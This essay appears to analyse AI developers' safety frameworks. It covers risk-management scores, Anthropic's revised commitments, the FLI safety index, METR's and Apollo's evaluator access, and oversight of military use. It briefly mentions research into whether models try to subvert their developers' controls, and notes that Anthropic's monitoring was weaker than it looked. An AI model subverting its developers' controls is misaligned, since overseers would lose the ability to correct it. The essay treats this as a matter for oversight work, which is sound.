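| Part of risk management | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
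| Treating risks, such as through safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |

The median score was slightly higher for safeguards than for identifying risks. In governance, a company with the median score could more than triple it by adopting what its competitors already promise, so immature science can't explain the low scores there. It is a more plausible explanation in risk analysis, where even combining the companies' best practices would yield a score of only 39 percent.

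Some of the lowest scores were for independent checks. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions. If a company promises only to consider a pause, outsiders can rarely show that it broke the promise.

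Stelling and colleagues report their detailed results under 13 headings, such as risk modelling, audit and transparency, none of which is about military use. The heading on unknown risks is probably the most relevant. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers outside their fixed categories, and a serious search might lead them to consider escalation or targeting errors.

The study assessed documents, not what companies did in practice, and some of those documents have since changed. Anthropic has rewritten its framework, so its 34 percent figure doesn't describe the current version.

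### Can a company keep a promise by changing it?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define its AI Safety Level 4 by the time it reached level 3. It released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 safeguards in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's policy still didn't publicly define level 4.

An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy defined the abilities that would call for level 4. But according to Obsolete, the policy lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that had been part of the original promise. Anthropic didn't mention in the main version history that it had dropped the promise, although it discussed the change in a marked-up PDF linked on the same page.

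Anthropic complied with the policy as it stood but not with what it had promised in 2023. A company has to be able to correct a policy it wrote before it understood the technology. But outsiders need to see each change and the reason for it to tell whether the company is correcting the policy or backing away from a commitment.

A safeguard can also fail without the company knowing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its past risk assessment for the worse. The company deserves credit for the disclosure, but outsiders could not have found the problem from public documents while it lasted.

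### The Future of Life Institute's safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers what companies do as well as what they promise. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public information and survey responses. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta came fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

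| Category | Highest grade | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | F |
| Current harms | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D- |

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios.

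Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety decisions that had lost Anthropic business, such as biological safeguards so strict that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. His examples show that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for safety, but not that it would pause in the situations covered by the promises it dropped.

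The index also criticizes the companies' military work. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned earlier bans and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. The reviewers faulted Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. US officials have alleged that leading Chinese AI companies have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny.

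*The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Amodei did not know how the military had used Claude, but said that even its use in that strike would not violate Anthropic's red lines, because a person made the final decision. He is probably right under the published wording, so the company could keep its promise even if its model had contributed to the children's deaths.

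Companies have some reason to complain about the grades. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several reviewers share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, so their low grades may partly reflect missing information, though they can't reasonably blame the reviewers for that. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes open-source developers. It also sees a risk in letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

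### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Outside researchers can learn more if a company shows them confidential documents. Anthropic did this for its August 2026 risk report, which covers misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change any conclusions. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. But examples that readers of the public version couldn't see led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

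METR had much more access for a second review, on 5 November. It studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought that the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Safety frameworks need this kind of check, because otherwise the company alone decides whether it has reached its own threshold.

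Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November review, and METR could say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, admitted that the company "redacted a lot". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him explaining that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

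METR doesn't accept payment for its work and relies on donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But the companies it evaluates give it free use of their models, and it needs their permission to see anything confidential. It therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with them, although its criticisms suggest that it hasn't been timid.

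### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague working on alignment. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

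Anthropic can't veto what the METR team publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

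In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what the four firms may see, depending on the assessment: versions of models saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and internal documents. Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether OpenAI would notice.

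The evaluators will have less freedom than employees. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo can speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

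OpenAI also has some control over the evidence. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the programme but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

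The table compares these forms of access.

| Reviewers | What they may see | Who controls publication | Military deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October review of Anthropic | Internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact any of it | Not a separate subject |
| METR, November review of Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Not the subject, which was automated AI research |
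| METR staff inside Anthropic | Roughly what risk assessment staff see, except for a few categories | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Not mentioned; customer data excluded |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, data, documents and staff | Assessors, with limits that vary by agreement | Not in the first assessments, which cover training and internal use |

Even if a company let evaluators study military use, giving them the same access as employees would not reveal much. Anthropic's own employees, for example, could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov.

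### Two kinds of secrecy

Company representatives told SIPRI's researchers that publishing too much about tests and safeguards could help attackers. Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters reporting carried by CNA.

A company can usually protect these details and still publish the result. Anthropic could tell the public that a classifier had a gap for eleven months without explaining how to exploit it. Trusted evaluators can also read the secret material and report their conclusions, as METR did. Their conclusions are harder to verify than those of a fully public study, but much more useful than the company's own statements alone.

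Classified use is different because the government, rather than the company, decides who gets a security clearance and whether that person needs the information. Anthropic could invite METR into its offices but not into a military command. The government may have to hide the name of a target or the source of a report, but it has a much weaker case for hiding whether a contract requires human approval, or whether anyone reviews the model's errors after a strike.

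### Who could check classified use?

If a US command connected OpenAI's model to armed drones in breach of the contract, the company's ordinary assessors couldn't find out. Cleared auditors, the Pentagon's inspector general, Congress and published statistics could each help with part of the problem.

Auditors with security clearances would come closest to extending the existing reviews. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes work on third-party compliance reviews, in which independent experts assess whether a company follows its safety framework. A cleared auditor could do the same for a classified contract by reading the secret clauses, examining the system's records and interviewing OpenAI's cleared engineers. But the auditor would need the government's clearance and its permission to publish. The contract would also have to guarantee access to the military command, since OpenAI's records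 might not show what the military had connected to the model.

An inspector general is better placed to investigate the command. US inspectors general work inside government agencies, and the Pentagon's has staff with security clearances and legal powers to obtain records. That office could question the officers who built the connection and the commander who approved it. But its main job is to find waste, abuse and violations of law or policy, not to enforce a supplier's promises. If the command had followed Pentagon policy but crossed OpenAI's public red line, the inspector general might find nothing wrong. The defence secretary can also block some investigations on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. The president can remove the inspector general.

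Congress can examine both the company and the military. Its committees can hold closed hearings, demand contracts and cut funding, and they can change the law if they find it allows too much. A single member has much less power, so Senator Warren could ask for the Pentagon's AI agreements but couldn't force Hegseth to hand them over. Legislators also need to know what to ask, and they would be more likely to discover the drone connection if an auditor or inspector general had to report such cases to them.

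Aggregate reporting would give the public less information but could begin sooner. US law lets technology companies publish, in broad ranges, how many national security requests for data they receive. An AI developer could publish how many government customers it has, how many exceptions to its usage policy it has approved for each type of work, and how often it has suspended a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic approve such exceptions themselves, so they could count them without access to military networks. The figures could show that a company had approved 12 exceptions for targeting in a year when it publicly mentioned only logistics and cyber defence, though they would not reveal the drone connection.

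The most useful system would combine security-cleared auditors, who check whether the company keeps its promises, with an inspector general, who checks the military's conduct, and would require both to report serious violations to Congress. Companies could also publish statistics without waiting for new laws. Even this system would mainly serve the country that uses the model. A foreign government that suspected an American model had been used to choose targets on its territory would have no right to see the auditors' findings, and could not easily tell whether the developer had kept its promises.
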